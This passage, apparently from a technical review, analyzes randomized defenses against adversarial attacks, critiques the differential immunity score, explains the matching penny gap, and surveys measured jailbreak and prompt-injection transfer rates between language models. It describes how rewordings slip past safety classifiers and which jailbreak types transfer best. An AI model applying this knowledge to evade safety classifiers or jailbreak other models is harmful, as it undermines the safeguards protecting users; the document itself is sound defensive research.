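| Convolutional network | 5.8% | 2.2% | 2.4% | 20.0% |
| Perceptron | 4.0% | 13.0% | 36.8% | 10.0% |
| Recurrent network | 4.1% | 12.1% | 6.8% | 40.0% |

According to the 2017 text, the optimal mixture fails about 24 percent of the time and the best single network, the convolutional one, fails 20 percent of the time. This cannot be right, because a mixture can put all its weight on the best network, so the optimal one cannot do worse. The 24 percent figure is close to the result for equal probabilities, under which the Carlini-Wagner exploit succeeds 23.3 percent of the time. The true optimum uses the convolutional network for about 60 percent of images and the perceptron for the rest, which lowers the attacker's success rate to 16.0 percent.

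Mixing therefore helps here by only 4 points, and even that gain is uncertain. The researchers ran the slow Carlini-Wagner attack on just 20 images, so the difference between 20 and 10 percent in the last column is two images. The experiment does support their warning about equal probabilities, which here are worse than no mixing.

The 2019 version replaced this experiment with one that used *ensemble adversarial training*, in which each network is also trained on images altered to fool the other networks. It expanded the attacker's list to nine exploits by applying three methods to each of three networks. The two new methods were DeepFool, which looks for the nearest point at which a network's answer changes, and projected gradient descent, which applies many small gradient steps.

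An exploit's strength against one network is a poor guide to the damage it does to a mixture. Before the extra training, projected gradient descent defeated each digit-reading network every time, but the exploit that most limited the gain from mixing came from the older and weaker fast gradient method. It was built on the convolutional network, where it worked 89.7 percent of the time, and it worked at least 72.8 percent of the time on the other two. The exploits built with DeepFool were nearly perfect on their own networks and mostly failed on the others.

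After the extra training, each network used alone was still vulnerable to an exploit that succeeded at least 95.6 percent of the time. But projected gradient exploits made for one network now worked against the others on only 12 to 31 percent of images, compared with 10 to 77 percent before. As a result, mixing the networks roughly halved the attacker's success rate, to about 45 percent. The training had done little to protect any single network against the new attacks, but it had made the networks vulnerable to different ones, and Sengupta could not explain why.

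### Whether the score predicts the gain

On their conference poster, Sengupta and colleagues equate low transferability with high differential immunity, and high differential immunity with larger gains. The dissertation supports this with four sets of networks, which gained 21.8 percentage points at a printed score of 0.11, 23.7 at 0.19, 20.7 at 0.34 and 50.3 at 0.78. It describes a general trend in which the gain is proportional to the score.

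Including the two remaining experiments from 2017 weakens the pattern. Every number in the table below is recalculated from the printed success rates. "Hardened" networks had gone through one of the two kinds of adversarial training. Fashion-MNIST is a collection of small pictures of clothing.

| Set of networks | Score δ | Best single network | Optimal mixture | Floor | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
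| Fashion-MNIST, 2019 | 0.11 | 97.0% | 75.2% | 70.6% | 21.8 |
| Digits, 2019 | 0.20 | 100% | 76.2% | 72.8% | 23.8 |
| Digits, 2017 | 0.29 | 88.4% | 70.9% | 63.6% | 17.5 |
| ImageNet | 0.40 | 77.8% | 58.1% | 47.7% | 19.7 |
| Digits, hardened, 2017 | 0.41 | 20.0% | 16.0% | 10.0% | 4.0 |
| Digits, hardened, 2019 | 0.79 | 95.6% | 44.9% | 19.0% | 50.7 |

Among the first five sets, the gain if anything falls as the score rises. The apparent trend depends on the last row, and one set of three networks is weak evidence for a general rule.

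Sengupta noticed that ImageNet had the smallest gain of his four sets. He argued that a gain of 20 points is more impressive there, because a random guess is right far less often among 1,000 categories than among 10. The argument is fair, but it does not make δ a better predictor of the gain. δ falls short partly because the gain also depends on how vulnerable the best single network is. In the hardened set from 2017, the attacker succeeds only 20 percent of the time before any mixing, so no mixture could gain more than 20 points, whatever its δ.

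Measuring the gain as a share of the original success rate removes this particular problem. In table order, the six shares are 22, 24, 20, 25, 20 and 53 percent. The first five are still nearly flat while the score rises from 0.11 to 0.41.

### A perfect score with almost no gain

Six experiments cannot settle how the score behaves in general, but small artificial examples can show how far it may mislead.

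In the previous section's example, each exploit breaks nine of ten configurations, and the attacker succeeds 90 percent of the time against the best mixture. Yet each exploit's highest success rate is 100 percent and its lowest is 0, so every fraction is 101/101 and δ is 1.

If each exploit breaks only one of the ten configurations, δ is again 1, but the attacker's success rate is 10 percent. The formula uses only the two extremes of each column, so δ does not depend on how many configurations an exploit breaks between them. That number largely determines how well the defense works.

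More configurations make this worse. With a hundred configurations and exploits that each fail on only one, δ is still 1, but the attacker succeeds 99 percent of the time. A defender could raise a low δ to 1 by adding, for each exploit, one configuration that resists it, yet gain very little if all the other exploits break that configuration.

### A low score caused by a harmless exploit

The score can also be far too pessimistic. In the report's opening example, each of the two configurations is vulnerable only to its own exploit. The score is 1, and choosing between them with a fair coin limits the attacker to a 50 percent chance of success. The table shows what happens when a third exploit works equally well on both configurations, as that exploit gets stronger.

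| Shared exploit's success rate on both | Score δ | Game value |
|---|---|---|
| No shared exploit | 1.00 | 50% |
| 1% | 0.50 | 50% |
| 5% | 0.17 | 50% |
| 20% | 0.05 | 50% |
| 50% | 0.02 | 50% |
| 75% | 0.01 | 75% |
| 100% | 0.01 | 100% |

At 5 percent, the fraction for the shared exploit is (5 − 5 + 1)/(5 + 1), or 0.17. No sensible attacker would use this exploit, since either of the others works ten times as often against the coin toss, but it still removes most of the score. The shared exploit starts to hurt the defender only when it reaches 50 percent, and by then the score is already close to zero. Between 50 and 100 percent, the game value doubles, while δ falls only from 0.02 to 0.01.

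The same thing happened in the hardened set from 2017. Its δ of 0.41 comes from the fast gradient exploit built on the convolutional network, which works on between 4.0 and 5.8 percent of images. Against the optimal mixture, this exploit succeeds about 5 percent of the time, while the attacker's better options succeed 16 percent of the time. Deleting it from the list would raise δ to 0.76 without changing the game value.

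The denominator was meant to make weak exploits count for less. It does this when two exploits have the same gap between their highest and lowest success rates, although the difference is tiny when the gap is zero and both rates are large. But a weak exploit usually has a small gap too. For example, a success rate that never exceeds 5 percent cannot vary by more than 5 percentage points.

### Percentages and fractions

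The score depends on whether attack success rates are written as percentages or fractions, although the attacks succeed equally often either way. The formula adds 1 to the rates, which is a small correction on a scale of 0 to 100 but a very large one on a scale of 0 to 1. Switching from percentages to fractions raises the score from 0.29 to 0.66 for the 2017 digits experiment and from 0.40 to 0.73 for ImageNet. An exploit that always works on every configuration would score 0.50 with fractions, compared with 0.01 with percentages.

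Switching between percentages and fractions can change which set scores higher, so a defender can't rely on the score to compare sets. With percentages, the hardened digits set from 2017 scores 0.41 and the one from 2019 scores 0.79, so the later set appears much better protected against shared exploits. With fractions, the scores are 0.93 and 0.90, which puts the earlier set slightly ahead.

The order changes because a different exploit now determines the score for the 2017 set. On the larger scale, it was the weak fast gradient exploit. On the smaller scale, that exploit has almost no effect on the score, and the Carlini-Wagner exploit determines it instead. Leaving out the added 1 would make the score independent of the scale, but the harmless exploit in the previous example would then lower the score further. Any exploit that worked equally often on both configurations would reduce the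 score to 0, however rarely it worked.

### What the score is still good for

A high score does guarantee a low floor. Because no success rate exceeds 100 percent, the second form of the formula implies that

$$F \le 101\,(1 - \delta),$$

with the floor F in percent. A score of 0.79 means that no exploit on the list works more than about 21 percent of the time on every configuration. In the hardened set from 2019, the true floor is 19 percent. The guarantee does not extend to the game value, as the example with ten configurations shows.

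A low score is a good reason to examine the exploit that produced it. If that exploit is strong, the floor is high. This happened for ImageNet and for the digits and Fashion-MNIST sets without adversarial training, where the exploit with the lowest fraction also set the floor. In both hardened sets, a weaker exploit produced the score and a different one set the floor. Reporting δ with the highest and lowest success rates of the exploit that produced it would let readers distinguish these cases.

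To calculate δ exactly, a defender needs every listed exploit's success rate on every configuration. These rates are also enough to calculate the floor and the game value, so using δ saves no measurement. It is hard to see why a defender who has them would use δ to choose the mixture's size or members.

Sengupta suggests a way to get an upper bound on δ with less work, by counting how many networks read each altered image correctly in a small sample. In one such test, with the fast gradient exploit built on the convolutional network, all three networks misread the same 4,788 of about 10,000 digits. Each network therefore fails on at least 48 percent of the images, which limits δ to at most 0.53. (Sengupta rounds the share to 49 percent and gets 0.51.) The bound is loose, since the δ he reports for that set is 0.19. But unlike δ or the table of averages, the count shows that on nearly half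 of the images one alteration fools all three networks, so no choice among them could have given the right answer.

Like the game value, δ covers only the exploits on the list, and a new exploit can lower it but never raise it. In one check on this in the 2019 experiments, the researchers trained a substitute network to imitate the whole randomized system and built an exploit on the substitute. The exploit succeeded about 68 percent of the time against the mixture, less than the 76 percent the attacker could already achieve, so the optimal probabilities did not change.

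That result is reassuring about one attack but may not hold for better ones. Yu, Gao and Xu found that leading attack methods considerably overestimate the robustness of ensembles trained to reduce transfer between their members. For such an ensemble, the measured attack success rates could be too low, which would make δ too high.

### Later measures

Sengupta's later work on monitoring electric grids kept the name but replaced the score with the stricter condition mentioned earlier, that each attack can cripple only one configuration, here a placement of sensors. This rules out the example in which every exploit breaks nine of ten configurations, which a δ of 1 allows. The condition is much easier to impose on a grid, where the designer can work out from the grid's layout what each attack disables, than on neural networks, whose shared weaknesses have to be found by testing.

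Research on *ensembles*, which combine the answers of several networks, uses other measures of difference. Liu, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Neural Network Ensembles against Deception*, treat an ensemble as more diverse when its prediction errors are more uniformly distributed, and report that this diversity is closely related to accuracy. Their measure serves a different purpose from δ, because an ensemble can correct one network's mistake if enough of the others are right, whereas a randomized defense uses the answer of whichever network it draws.

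Some newer systems combine random selection with voting. In *HybridMTD*, Tahayori, Saad and colleagues (2025) draw a random subset of models for each input and let the subset vote. They measured accuracy and robustness under seven attacks on images, text, network traffic records and medical signals, and found that the method did better than single models and traditional moving-target defenses. For a defender choosing between systems, such direct results are more useful than a differential immunity score, provided that the tested attacks are as strong as the ones the system will face.

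## When mixing beats the best single configuration

The game value and differential immunity are both based on average success rates and assume an attacker who commits to the same exploit for every request. Attackers can often do better by tailoring the exploit to the request. For example, someone who wants a particular answer from a language model knows the request in advance and can look for wording that works for it. Whether mixing helps against this attacker depends on which requests each configuration fails on and whether the same altered request makes several configurations fail, and averages don't include either fact.

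Suppose the attacker can replace each request with any altered version from an allowed set. For images, this set usually contains every image within a small distance of the original. A configuration is *vulnerable* on a request if at least one allowed version defeats it, and its *risk* is the share of requests on which it is vulnerable. As before, the attacker knows the probability of each configuration but not which one will be drawn.

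Suppose a defender flips a fair coin to choose between two configurations, each vulnerable on 50 of 100 requests. The attacker's success rate then depends on the overlap between the two sets of vulnerable requests.

| Vulnerable requests | Risk of each configuration | Risk of the coin toss |
|---|---|---|
| Same 50, and one altered version defeats both | 50% | 50% |
| Same 50, but no altered version defeats both | 50% | 25% |
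| Opposite halves | 50% | 50% |

In the last row, the configurations are vulnerable on opposite halves of the requests, so exactly one of them is vulnerable on each request. The attacker aims at that one and succeeds whenever the coin picks it, so the attack works half the time on all 100 requests instead of every time on 50. Using configurations that fail on different requests is therefore not enough to make a randomized defense safer. The coin toss helps only on requests where both configurations are vulnerable and the attacker has to guess which one to aim at.

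### The matching penny gap

Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, introduced a measure of this effect for a single input. The *matching penny gap* is the probability of drawing a configuration that is vulnerable on the input, minus the largest probability of drawing one that a single altered version defeats. If $p_n$ is the probability of configuration *n*, the gap for input *x* is

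$$g(x) = \sum_{n \,\in\, V(x)} p_n \;-\; \max_{a} \sum_{n \,\in\, D(x,a)} p_n,$$

where $V(x)$ is the set of configurations vulnerable on *x* and $D(x,a)$ is the set that altered version *a* defeats.

Suppose a defender uses configuration A 50 percent of the time, B 30 percent and C 20 percent, and each can be defeated by some altered version of the same request. One version defeats A and B, another defeats B and C, and none defeats all three. The attacker does best with the version that defeats A and B, which succeeds 80 percent of the time. An attacker facing any one configuration alone could succeed 100 percent of the time, so the gap is 20 percentage points.

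The name comes from matching pennies, a game in which two players each secretly turn a coin to heads or tails, and one of them wins if the coins match. An attacker facing two configurations with no shared exploit is like the player who needs a match, because the attack works only if it targets the configuration the defender drew.

The main theorem is that a mixture's risk equals the average risk of its members minus the average gap. With $\eta_n$ for the risk of configuration *n*,

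$$\eta_{\text{mix}} = \sum_n p_n\,\eta_n \;-\; \mathbb{E}_x\big[g(x)\big].$$

The proof compares two attackers. The first learns which configuration was drawn before choosing an altered version of the request, so it succeeds whenever that configuration is vulnerable. Its success rate over many requests is the members' average risk. The second must choose before the draw, so its best option on each request is the version that defeats the largest share of the mixture. On each request $x$, the two attackers' chances of success differ by $g(x)$, and averaging this difference over requests gives the theorem.

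The gap is therefore what the attacker loses by not knowing the draw. The proof also gives a second way to write the risk:

$$\eta_{\text{mix}} = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{a} \sum_{n \,\in\, D(x,a)} p_n\Big].$$

This is the expected largest share of the mixture that one altered input can defeat, with each configuration weighted by its probability. This form is often easier to calculate because it does not require each configuration's separate risk.

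Since the gap is never negative, a mixture is never riskier than its members are on average. But a defender could run only the safest member, so the mixture should be compared with that member. The mixture has lower risk only if the average gap exceeds the difference between the members' average risk and the safest member's risk. If all members are equally risky, any positive average gap is enough. If one is much safer than the others, the average gap must be large enough to offset the added risk of sometimes drawing the others.

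Gnecco Heredia and colleagues give two extreme examples. In the first, there is only one input, and each classifier in an infinite family is vulnerable to a different altered version of it. Any single classifier has a risk of 100 percent, while a mixture spread evenly over the whole family has a risk of 0. In the second, the classifiers' boundaries are nested, like contour lines on a map. An altered input that crosses the boundary hardest to reach also crosses the easier ones, so the gap between the mixture and the best single classifier is always 0.

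Nested boundaries are easy to create by accident. Suppose a defender uses one safety classifier to score each prompt for harmfulness, and randomizes the cutoff above which the system blocks it. Any rewording that gets a harmful prompt under the strictest cutoff also gets it under the rest, so attackers don't need to guess which cutoff is in use. Randomizing the cutoff also lets more harmful prompts through than always using the strictest one.

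### Two configurations

For two configurations, a single condition settles whether mixing helps. Let *b* be the share of requests on which both A and B are vulnerable but no altered version defeats both. If the defender uses A with probability *p*, the gap on each of these requests is the smaller of *p* and 1 − *p*, and it is 0 on all other requests. The theorem then gives

$$\eta_{\text{mix}} = p\,\eta_A + (1-p)\,\eta_B - b\,\min(p,\,1-p).$$

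The last term has the same form as Vorobeychik and Li's formula for the error of an attacker who tries to copy a randomized classifier.

Dbouk and Shanbhag proved that mixing beats both configurations if and only if

$$b > |\eta_A - \eta_B|.$$

When this holds, the best mixture is always half and half, and its risk is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,(\eta_A + \eta_B - b).$$

As *p* increases from zero, where only B is used, the risk changes at the constant rate $\eta_A - \eta_B - b$ until *p* reaches one half, and at the rate $\eta_A - \eta_B + b$ after that. If *b* exceeds the difference between the two configurations' risks, the risk falls and then rises, and is lowest at *p* = 1/2. Otherwise it never changes direction, so one of the two configurations alone does at least as well as any mixture.

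Here is an example with 100 requests. The last three columns give the expected number on which the attacker succeeds.

| Requests | What defeats the configurations | A alone | B alone | Fair coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | One altered version defeats both | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 15 | Each falls, but only to a different version | 15 | 15 | 7.5 |
| 15 | Only A is vulnerable | 15 | 0 | 7.5 |
| 10 | Only B is vulnerable | 0 | 10 | 5 |
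| 40 | Neither is vulnerable | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **100** | **Total** | **50** | **45** | **40** |

A and B have risks of 50 and 45 percent, and choosing between them by coin toss lowers the risk to 40 percent. The condition holds because *b*, at 15 percent, exceeds the 5-point difference between the two risks. The theorem gives the same result, since subtracting the average gap of 7.5 points (half of *b*) from the average risk of 47.5 percent leaves 40 percent.

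Now suppose that one altered version defeats both configurations on 31 requests instead of 20, and that the attacker has to choose which configuration to target on only 4 instead of 15. Nothing else changes, so A and B still have risks of 50 and 45 percent. But the coin toss now has a risk of 31 + 2 + 7.5 + 5 = 45.5 percent, which is slightly worse than running B alone. Measuring A and B separately would not reveal this change.

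The condition also implies that mixing cannot help if one configuration's risk is more than twice the other's. Both configurations are vulnerable on every request counted in *b*, so *b* cannot exceed the smaller risk. With risks of 20 and 45 percent, for example, *b* would have to exceed 25 percent, but it can be at most 20.

An early randomized defense for image classifiers did not meet this condition well. In *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (2020), Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues combined a fairly robust network with one that attackers could always defeat, and used the robust one 90 percent of the time. Dbouk and Shanbhag point out that a 90/10 split can never be the only best choice for two classifiers, which is one sign that the reported gains came from a weak test. Stronger attacks later broke the defense.

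With three configurations, the defender needs to check only ten mixtures, at least one of which is optimal: each configuration alone, each pair at half and half, all three equally, and one at one half with the others at a quarter each. Larger sets have too many candidates to check, but a step-by-step search still works, because a mixture that no small change can improve is the best overall. Dbouk and Shanbhag's search tests the current mixture, shifts probability away from the configurations that failed most often, and repeats. It converges on the best mixture for the training data, provided the attack used at each step finds the most damaging altered input.

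They also warn that *b* is hard to make large in practice, because altered inputs that defeat one network so often defeat another.

### Fixed rules that do as well as a mixture

A defender with several configurations could run all of them and combine the answers by a fixed rule instead of choosing one at random. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues proved that, for tasks with two possible answers, some rule of this kind always does at least as well as the random mixture.

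Suppose the defender has *M* safety classifiers, each of which either flags a prompt or lets it pass, and picks one at random with equal probability. The defender could instead use a fixed rule that blocks a prompt if at least *k* classifiers flag it, for some *k* from 1 to *M*. If the attacker's best rewording of a harmful prompt gets past *j* classifiers, it succeeds against the mixture with probability *j*/*M*. The other *M* − *j* classifiers flag it, so it also gets past the *j* fixed rules that require more than *M* − *j* flags. The mixture's risk therefore equals the average risk of the *M* fixed rules, so the best fixed rule has a risk no higher than the mixture's.

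The same argument works for harmless prompts that the system wrongly blocks. If the defender uses unequal probabilities, each classifier's flag counts in proportion to its probability, and the average over rules becomes weighted.

Suppose A and B from the 100-request example are safety classifiers and all 100 requests are harmful. Suppose also that A wrongly flags 2 percent of harmless requests, B wrongly flags 3 percent, and they never wrongly flag the same request.

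| Rule | Harmful requests that get through | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| A alone | 50% | 2% |
| B alone | 45% | 3% |
| Fair coin between A and B | 40% | 2.5% |
| Block if either flags | 20% | 5% |
| Block only if both flag | 60% | 0% |

Blocking a request when either classifier flags it halves the attacker's success rate compared with the coin toss, because only a shared exploit gets through, but it also doubles the number of wrongly blocked requests. In both columns, the coin toss lies exactly halfway between the last two rules. So if the defender gives each kind of error a fixed weight, one of those two rules is at least as good as the coin toss.

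Mixing can beat the best single configuration when there is a hard limit on one kind of error. If the defender may block at most 3 percent of harmless requests, the coin toss lets through fewer harmful requests than any other permitted option in the table. This does not contradict the theorem, which is about a single total of errors.

Mixing can also beat every single classifier of a given type and still do worse than a fixed rule that combines the same classifiers. In another of Gnecco Heredia and colleagues' examples, a straight line must separate one heavily weighted point from three lighter ones, and an attacker can move each point by up to one unit. No line has a risk below 33.3 percent, but choosing between two good lines by coin toss has a risk of 25 percent. A fixed rule that assigns a point to the heavy point's class only if both lines do so makes no errors under any allowed move.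 The rule's boundary has a corner, so no single line can reproduce it.

Whether mixing helps therefore depends on which classifiers the defender could have used instead. If the available set includes every classifier that can be built from its members through "either" and "both" combinations, no mixture drawn from the set can have a lower risk than its single classifiers can achieve. The set of all two-class classifiers meets this condition, but the set of straight-line classifiers does not.

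These results seem to contradict Pinot and colleagues' proof that, for any deterministic classifier in a two-class task, some randomized classifier does better, but the two analyses assume different attackers. Pinot and colleagues' attacker incurs a small penalty for each input it alters, or for how far it moves the input, which could represent computing effort or the risk of detection. It therefore moves only the inputs close enough to the boundary to cross it. The strip just inside the boundary then no longer contains inputs from its own class, so the defender would do better to relabel it, after which the attacker would adapt again. As a result, no fixed classifier is stable. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues' attacker faces no penalty. That seems closer to jailbreaks, where trying another rewording takes little effort, unless failed attempts lead the provider to close the account.

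The best practical argument for mixing is that it saves computation. A fixed rule that combines configurations has to run all of them on every request, while a mixture runs only one. Dbouk and Shanbhag compared the two approaches using sets of four networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. A mixture of networks trained for mixing classified 52.13 percent of attacked images correctly, compared with 48.7 percent for a single network of the same design. An ensemble that averaged the scores of all four networks reached 52.15 percent but needed four times as much computation as the mixture.

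An ensemble that averages scores can also be riskier than its worst member, as Dbouk and Shanbhag show, while a mixture cannot. The two-class theorem guarantees only that some threshold works at least as well as the mixture, and the defender still has to find it.

### More than two classes

With three or more possible answers, randomization can beat every fixed rule, however complicated. *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues, 2025) shows when this can happen for a finite set of data points.

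Two points of different classes conflict if the attacker can move both to the same place. A deterministic classifier always gives the same answer there, so it must be wrong about at least one of them. It can therefore fully protect only a set of points in which no two conflict. A randomized classifier can protect points partially by giving each possible answer some of the time, as long as the probabilities at any one place add up to no more than 1.

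In one example, five equally likely points of different classes form a ring, and each conflicts only with its two neighbors. A deterministic classifier can protect at most two of them, such as the first and third, so its risk is at least 60 percent. Wherever an attacker can move two neighbors to the same input, a randomized classifier can answer with each neighbor's class half the time. Every point is then safe with probability one half, so the risk falls to 50 percent. The calculation uses fractional weights, as the formula for the game value did, but here the weights belong to inputs.

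The smallest example has three points, and the attacker can bring any two of them together but not all three. A deterministic classifier can protect only one point, so its risk is 66.7 percent, and randomization again lowers the risk to 50 percent. The 2023 paper analyzes this case as a mixture of six classifiers, one for each order of priority among the three answers. At every point, four of the six classifiers are vulnerable, but the attacker can defeat only three with one move. The matching penny gap is therefore 4/6 − 3/6 = 1/6, which equals the difference between the two risks.

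The advantage of randomizing grows with the number of classes. Suppose there are *K* equally likely points, each from a different class, and an attacker can move any two of them to the same input but no three. The best deterministic classifier protects only one point, so its risk is 1 − 1/*K*, while the best randomized classifier's risk stays at 50 percent as *K* grows. With ten classes, randomization lowers the risk from 90 to 50 percent.

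Randomization can help only if the pattern of conflicts contains at least one of three structures. The first is a group of points in which every pair conflicts but the attacker cannot bring all the points together, as in the example with three points. The second is a ring with an odd number of points, at least five, in which each point conflicts only with its two neighbors. The third is the reverse of such a ring, in which each point conflicts with every other point except its two neighbors.

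None of these structures can occur with only two classes. Two points can conflict only if they belong to different classes, so the two classes would have to alternate around a ring, which is impossible when the ring has an odd number of points. This agrees with the earlier two-class theorem.

Mixing can beat the best single classifier only if these structures are present, but they don't guarantee an advantage, which also depends on how likely each point is. A computer can check for the structures efficiently, but deciding whether the advantage reaches a given size is co-NP-complete, so probably no method is fast in every case. The comparison also assumes that the defender can build any possible classifier. For a defender deciding whether to mix five networks that are already trained, the matching penny gap is a more useful measure.

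### Which assumptions hold for jailbreaks

The theory comes from image classification, but the proof of its main theorem needs only a set of allowed versions for each request and a record of which configurations each version defeats. Dbouk and Shanbhag stress that their results hold for any classifiers and any closed and bounded set of alterations. The set of all prompts up to a fixed length is finite, so it meets this condition.

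It is difficult to decide which prompts to allow the attacker. In image experiments, the limit on changes is meant to keep the correct answer the same. Jailbreaks have no such natural limit, because they can be much longer than the request they contain and look nothing like it. Allowing more prompts cannot lower the mixture's risk, but it can move the matching penny gap in either direction. A new prompt may widen the gap by defeating a configuration that nothing defeated before, or narrow it by defeating two configurations that previously required separate prompts. A gap measured on short rewordings may therefore not hold for longer ones.

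Testing can also make mixing look better than it is. The theorem assumes an attacker who finds the best altered version of every request, but red teams find only some of the versions that work. If they miss shared exploits, they overestimate the gap. In the 100-request example, testers who overlooked the shared exploit on 11 of 31 requests would predict a risk of 40 percent for the coin toss, when it is really 45.5 percent. They would then choose to mix, even though running B alone is safer.

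Language models also usually sample their answers, so the same prompt may succeed on one try and fail on the next. The gap theorem still holds if each entry becomes a probability of success instead of a yes or no, but the half-and-half rule does not. If the two exploits in the table that introduced the game value are rewordings of a single request, the best mixture draws A 60 percent of the time. The rule remains exact for safety classifiers that always give the same verdict on the same prompt.

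The two-class theorem fits safety classifiers well, since they either block or allow. It also extends to whole models if a refusal counts as a flag and the system answers only when every model would. A jailbreak then has to work on all the models at once, but the system has to run every model and refuses more harmless requests. The advantage of randomization with many classes probably matters less here. It arises when an altered input could have come from several classes that each need a different answer, while a jailbreak defense mostly has two options, helping and refusing.

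Risk in this theory is also an average over requests that the attacker does not choose. That assumption fits a camera that photographs whatever passes in front of it, but a person attacking a chatbot may have one goal in mind or may accept any of several harmful answers. In the first version of the 100-request example, an attacker who can choose among the requests will pick one of the 20 with a shared exploit and succeed every time, even though the mixture's risk is 40 percent. On the other requests, the coin toss protects only against a single attempt, because an attacker who can retry will eventually guess the draw.

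## Measured transfer of jailbreaks between language models

Researchers usually publish jailbreak success rates on language models to show how well a new attack works, but a defender can also use them to estimate overlap, the floor and the game value. The rates depend heavily on how the researchers counted successes, so two tables for the same models can lead to very different estimates of the gain from mixing.

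### What a transfer table records

In a transfer experiment, researchers develop jailbreaks on a *source* model and send them unchanged to a *target* model. Each entry in the resulting table is the percentage of these jailbreaks that succeed on the target. If every model serves as both source and target, the table has the same form as the one for the digit-reading networks, with each source supplying one exploit and each target serving as one configuration.

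Some researchers replay every jailbreak, while others replay only those that worked on the source. Suppose an attack succeeds on a share α of requests on the source. Of the prompts that succeeded there, a share *t* also works on the target, and of those that failed there, a share *f* works on the target. The transfer rate over all prompts is

$$\eta = \alpha t + (1-\alpha) f.$$

If α is 50 percent, *t* is 60 percent and *f* is 10 percent, researchers who replay every prompt report 35 percent, and those who replay only the successful ones report 60 percent. The 35 percent figure belongs in a table of success rates because it covers all requests, whereas the 60 percent figure applies only when the attacker already has a prompt that works on the source. *ICON* (2026) reports rates for successful prompts only, including 95.9 percent from Claude 4.5 to GPT-4o and 67.9 percent from GPT-4o to Qwen-Max.

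The score required to count as a successful jailbreak can matter even more. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) replayed 40 jailbreaks from the open-weight model gpt-oss-120B on GPT-5 and used a language model to score each answer from 0 to 5. A 4 means nearly complete instructions that a competent person could use, and a 5 means a detailed guide that a novice could follow. The transfer rate is 70 percent (28 jailbreaks) if success requires at least a 4, but 17.5 percent (7 jailbreaks) if it requires a 5.

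*GUARD* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a looser test, which counts a jailbreak as successful if the answer is different enough from a refusal. Transfer rates were above 60 percent between every pair of models tested, and the highest was 81.8 percent, from Vicuna-13B to LongChat-7B. Human raters found jailbroken answers from GPT-3.5 harmful, but on other models the test may also count merely evasive or useless answers.

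A fairly accurate judge can still distort low rates. *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (Shukla, Ritik and colleagues, 2026) used a judge that was right on 94.71 percent of a validation set. If such a judge errs equally often on harmful and harmless answers, a model that never gives harmful help will still appear to fail 5.3 percent of the time. These errors hardly affect a measured rate of 50 percent, but they could account for all of a measured rate of 2 percent.

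Success rates also depend on the number of attempts. The search in *ContextualJailbreak* broke gpt-oss-120B on 40 percent of harmful behaviors within 10 attempts and on 90 percent within 100. The source model's rate usually comes from a search like this, while each target model gets a single replay. If the source model samples its answers at random, some attacks succeed on it by luck and may fail when repeated.

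In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) reran 2,679 successful indirect prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in an email, file or web page that an AI agent reads while working for a user. These are not jailbreaks, but researchers measure their transfer in the same way. Many of the injections failed when rerun, even on the model they had originally broken. The researchers warn that the results may be unreliable because they ran each attack only once per model.

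Transfer experiments may target a bare model or a product with filters around it. Dziemian and colleagues asked vendors to turn off any filters they apply by default. *ContextualJailbreak* used public APIs, found low transfer to Anthropic's models and attributed this to Anthropic's training, but its experiment could not rule out filters as the cause. *JailBound* (2026) found a similar pattern and says that its experiments do not separate the two explanations. A defender who uses models through an API can treat each model and its filters as one configuration, but has to measure transfer again when a provider changes its filters.

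In the "transfer attack" that Shukla and colleagues describe, the attacker learns which of 70 known jailbreaks work best on a model and then uses them for new requests to the same model. The attack's average success rate of up to 97 percent on 15 open-weight models therefore does not measure transfer between models. The study contains some evidence that models' vulnerabilities do not overlap completely. On the gpt-oss models, choosing jailbreaks for each model raised the success rate by around 40 percent compared with using the jailbreaks that were strongest on average across all models.

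### The early dispute over universality

In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) claimed that a single adversarial suffix could work for many harmful requests, making it a universal jailbreak, and that suffixes developed on open models also worked on commercial ones. According to *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026), suffixes made for Vicuna and Guanaco succeeded more than 85 percent of the time on GPT-3.5 and more than 45 percent on GPT-4 and Claude 1.

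In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) disputed the second claim. They found that such suffixes often failed on models trained on people's preferences between answers. In the same year, Schaeffer and colleagues looked for images that would jailbreak several models that accept pictures, but found none that transferred reliably. Image attacks still seem to transfer poorly to the strongest models. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes an attack developed on a model with 7 billion parameters and reports only limited transfer to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

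These failures do not extend to every kind of jailbreak. The 40 jailbreaks that transferred to GPT-5 at a rate of 70 percent were conversations in ordinary language, developed on a single open-weight model. A transfer rate measured for suffixes or images is therefore weak evidence about other types of attack.

Dziemian and colleagues describe a cluster of 63 nearly identical successful injections that spans 21 scenarios and nine models. Those scenarios and models form 189 combinations, so the 63 successes can cover at most a third of them. The cluster shows that one template is easy to adapt, but it doesn't show that any single text is "universal" in the sense of working everywhere.

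### Concentration and the transfer ratio

*SoK*, the review of jailbreak defenses mentioned earlier, proposes two measures that go beyond a plain success rate. The first is the *concentration index per attack*, or CIPA. If an attack succeeds at rate $e_n$ on model *n*, and there are *N* models, then

$$\text{CIPA} = \sum_{n=1}^{N} \left(\frac{e_n}{\sum_{k=1}^{N} e_k}\right)^2.$$

CIPA is 1 if the attack works on only one model and 1/*N* if it works equally well on all *N* models. Its reciprocal is roughly the number of models the attack affects. Economists use the same formula to measure how far a few firms dominate a market.

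The review calculated CIPA for 13 attacks on ten models. The LLM-Adaptive attack scored 0.16, which corresponds to about six models, and it did succeed at least 91 percent of the time on six of the ten. It succeeded 5 percent of the time on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and never on o1-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash or Qwen2.5-Max. CodeAttacker scored 0.11, close to the minimum of 0.10, and its success rates ranged from 28 to 80 percent.

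CIPA uses an exploit's success rate on every model, so it can detect differences that differential immunity misses. In the example with ten configurations in a circle, CIPA is 1 if each exploit breaks one configuration and 0.11 if each breaks nine.

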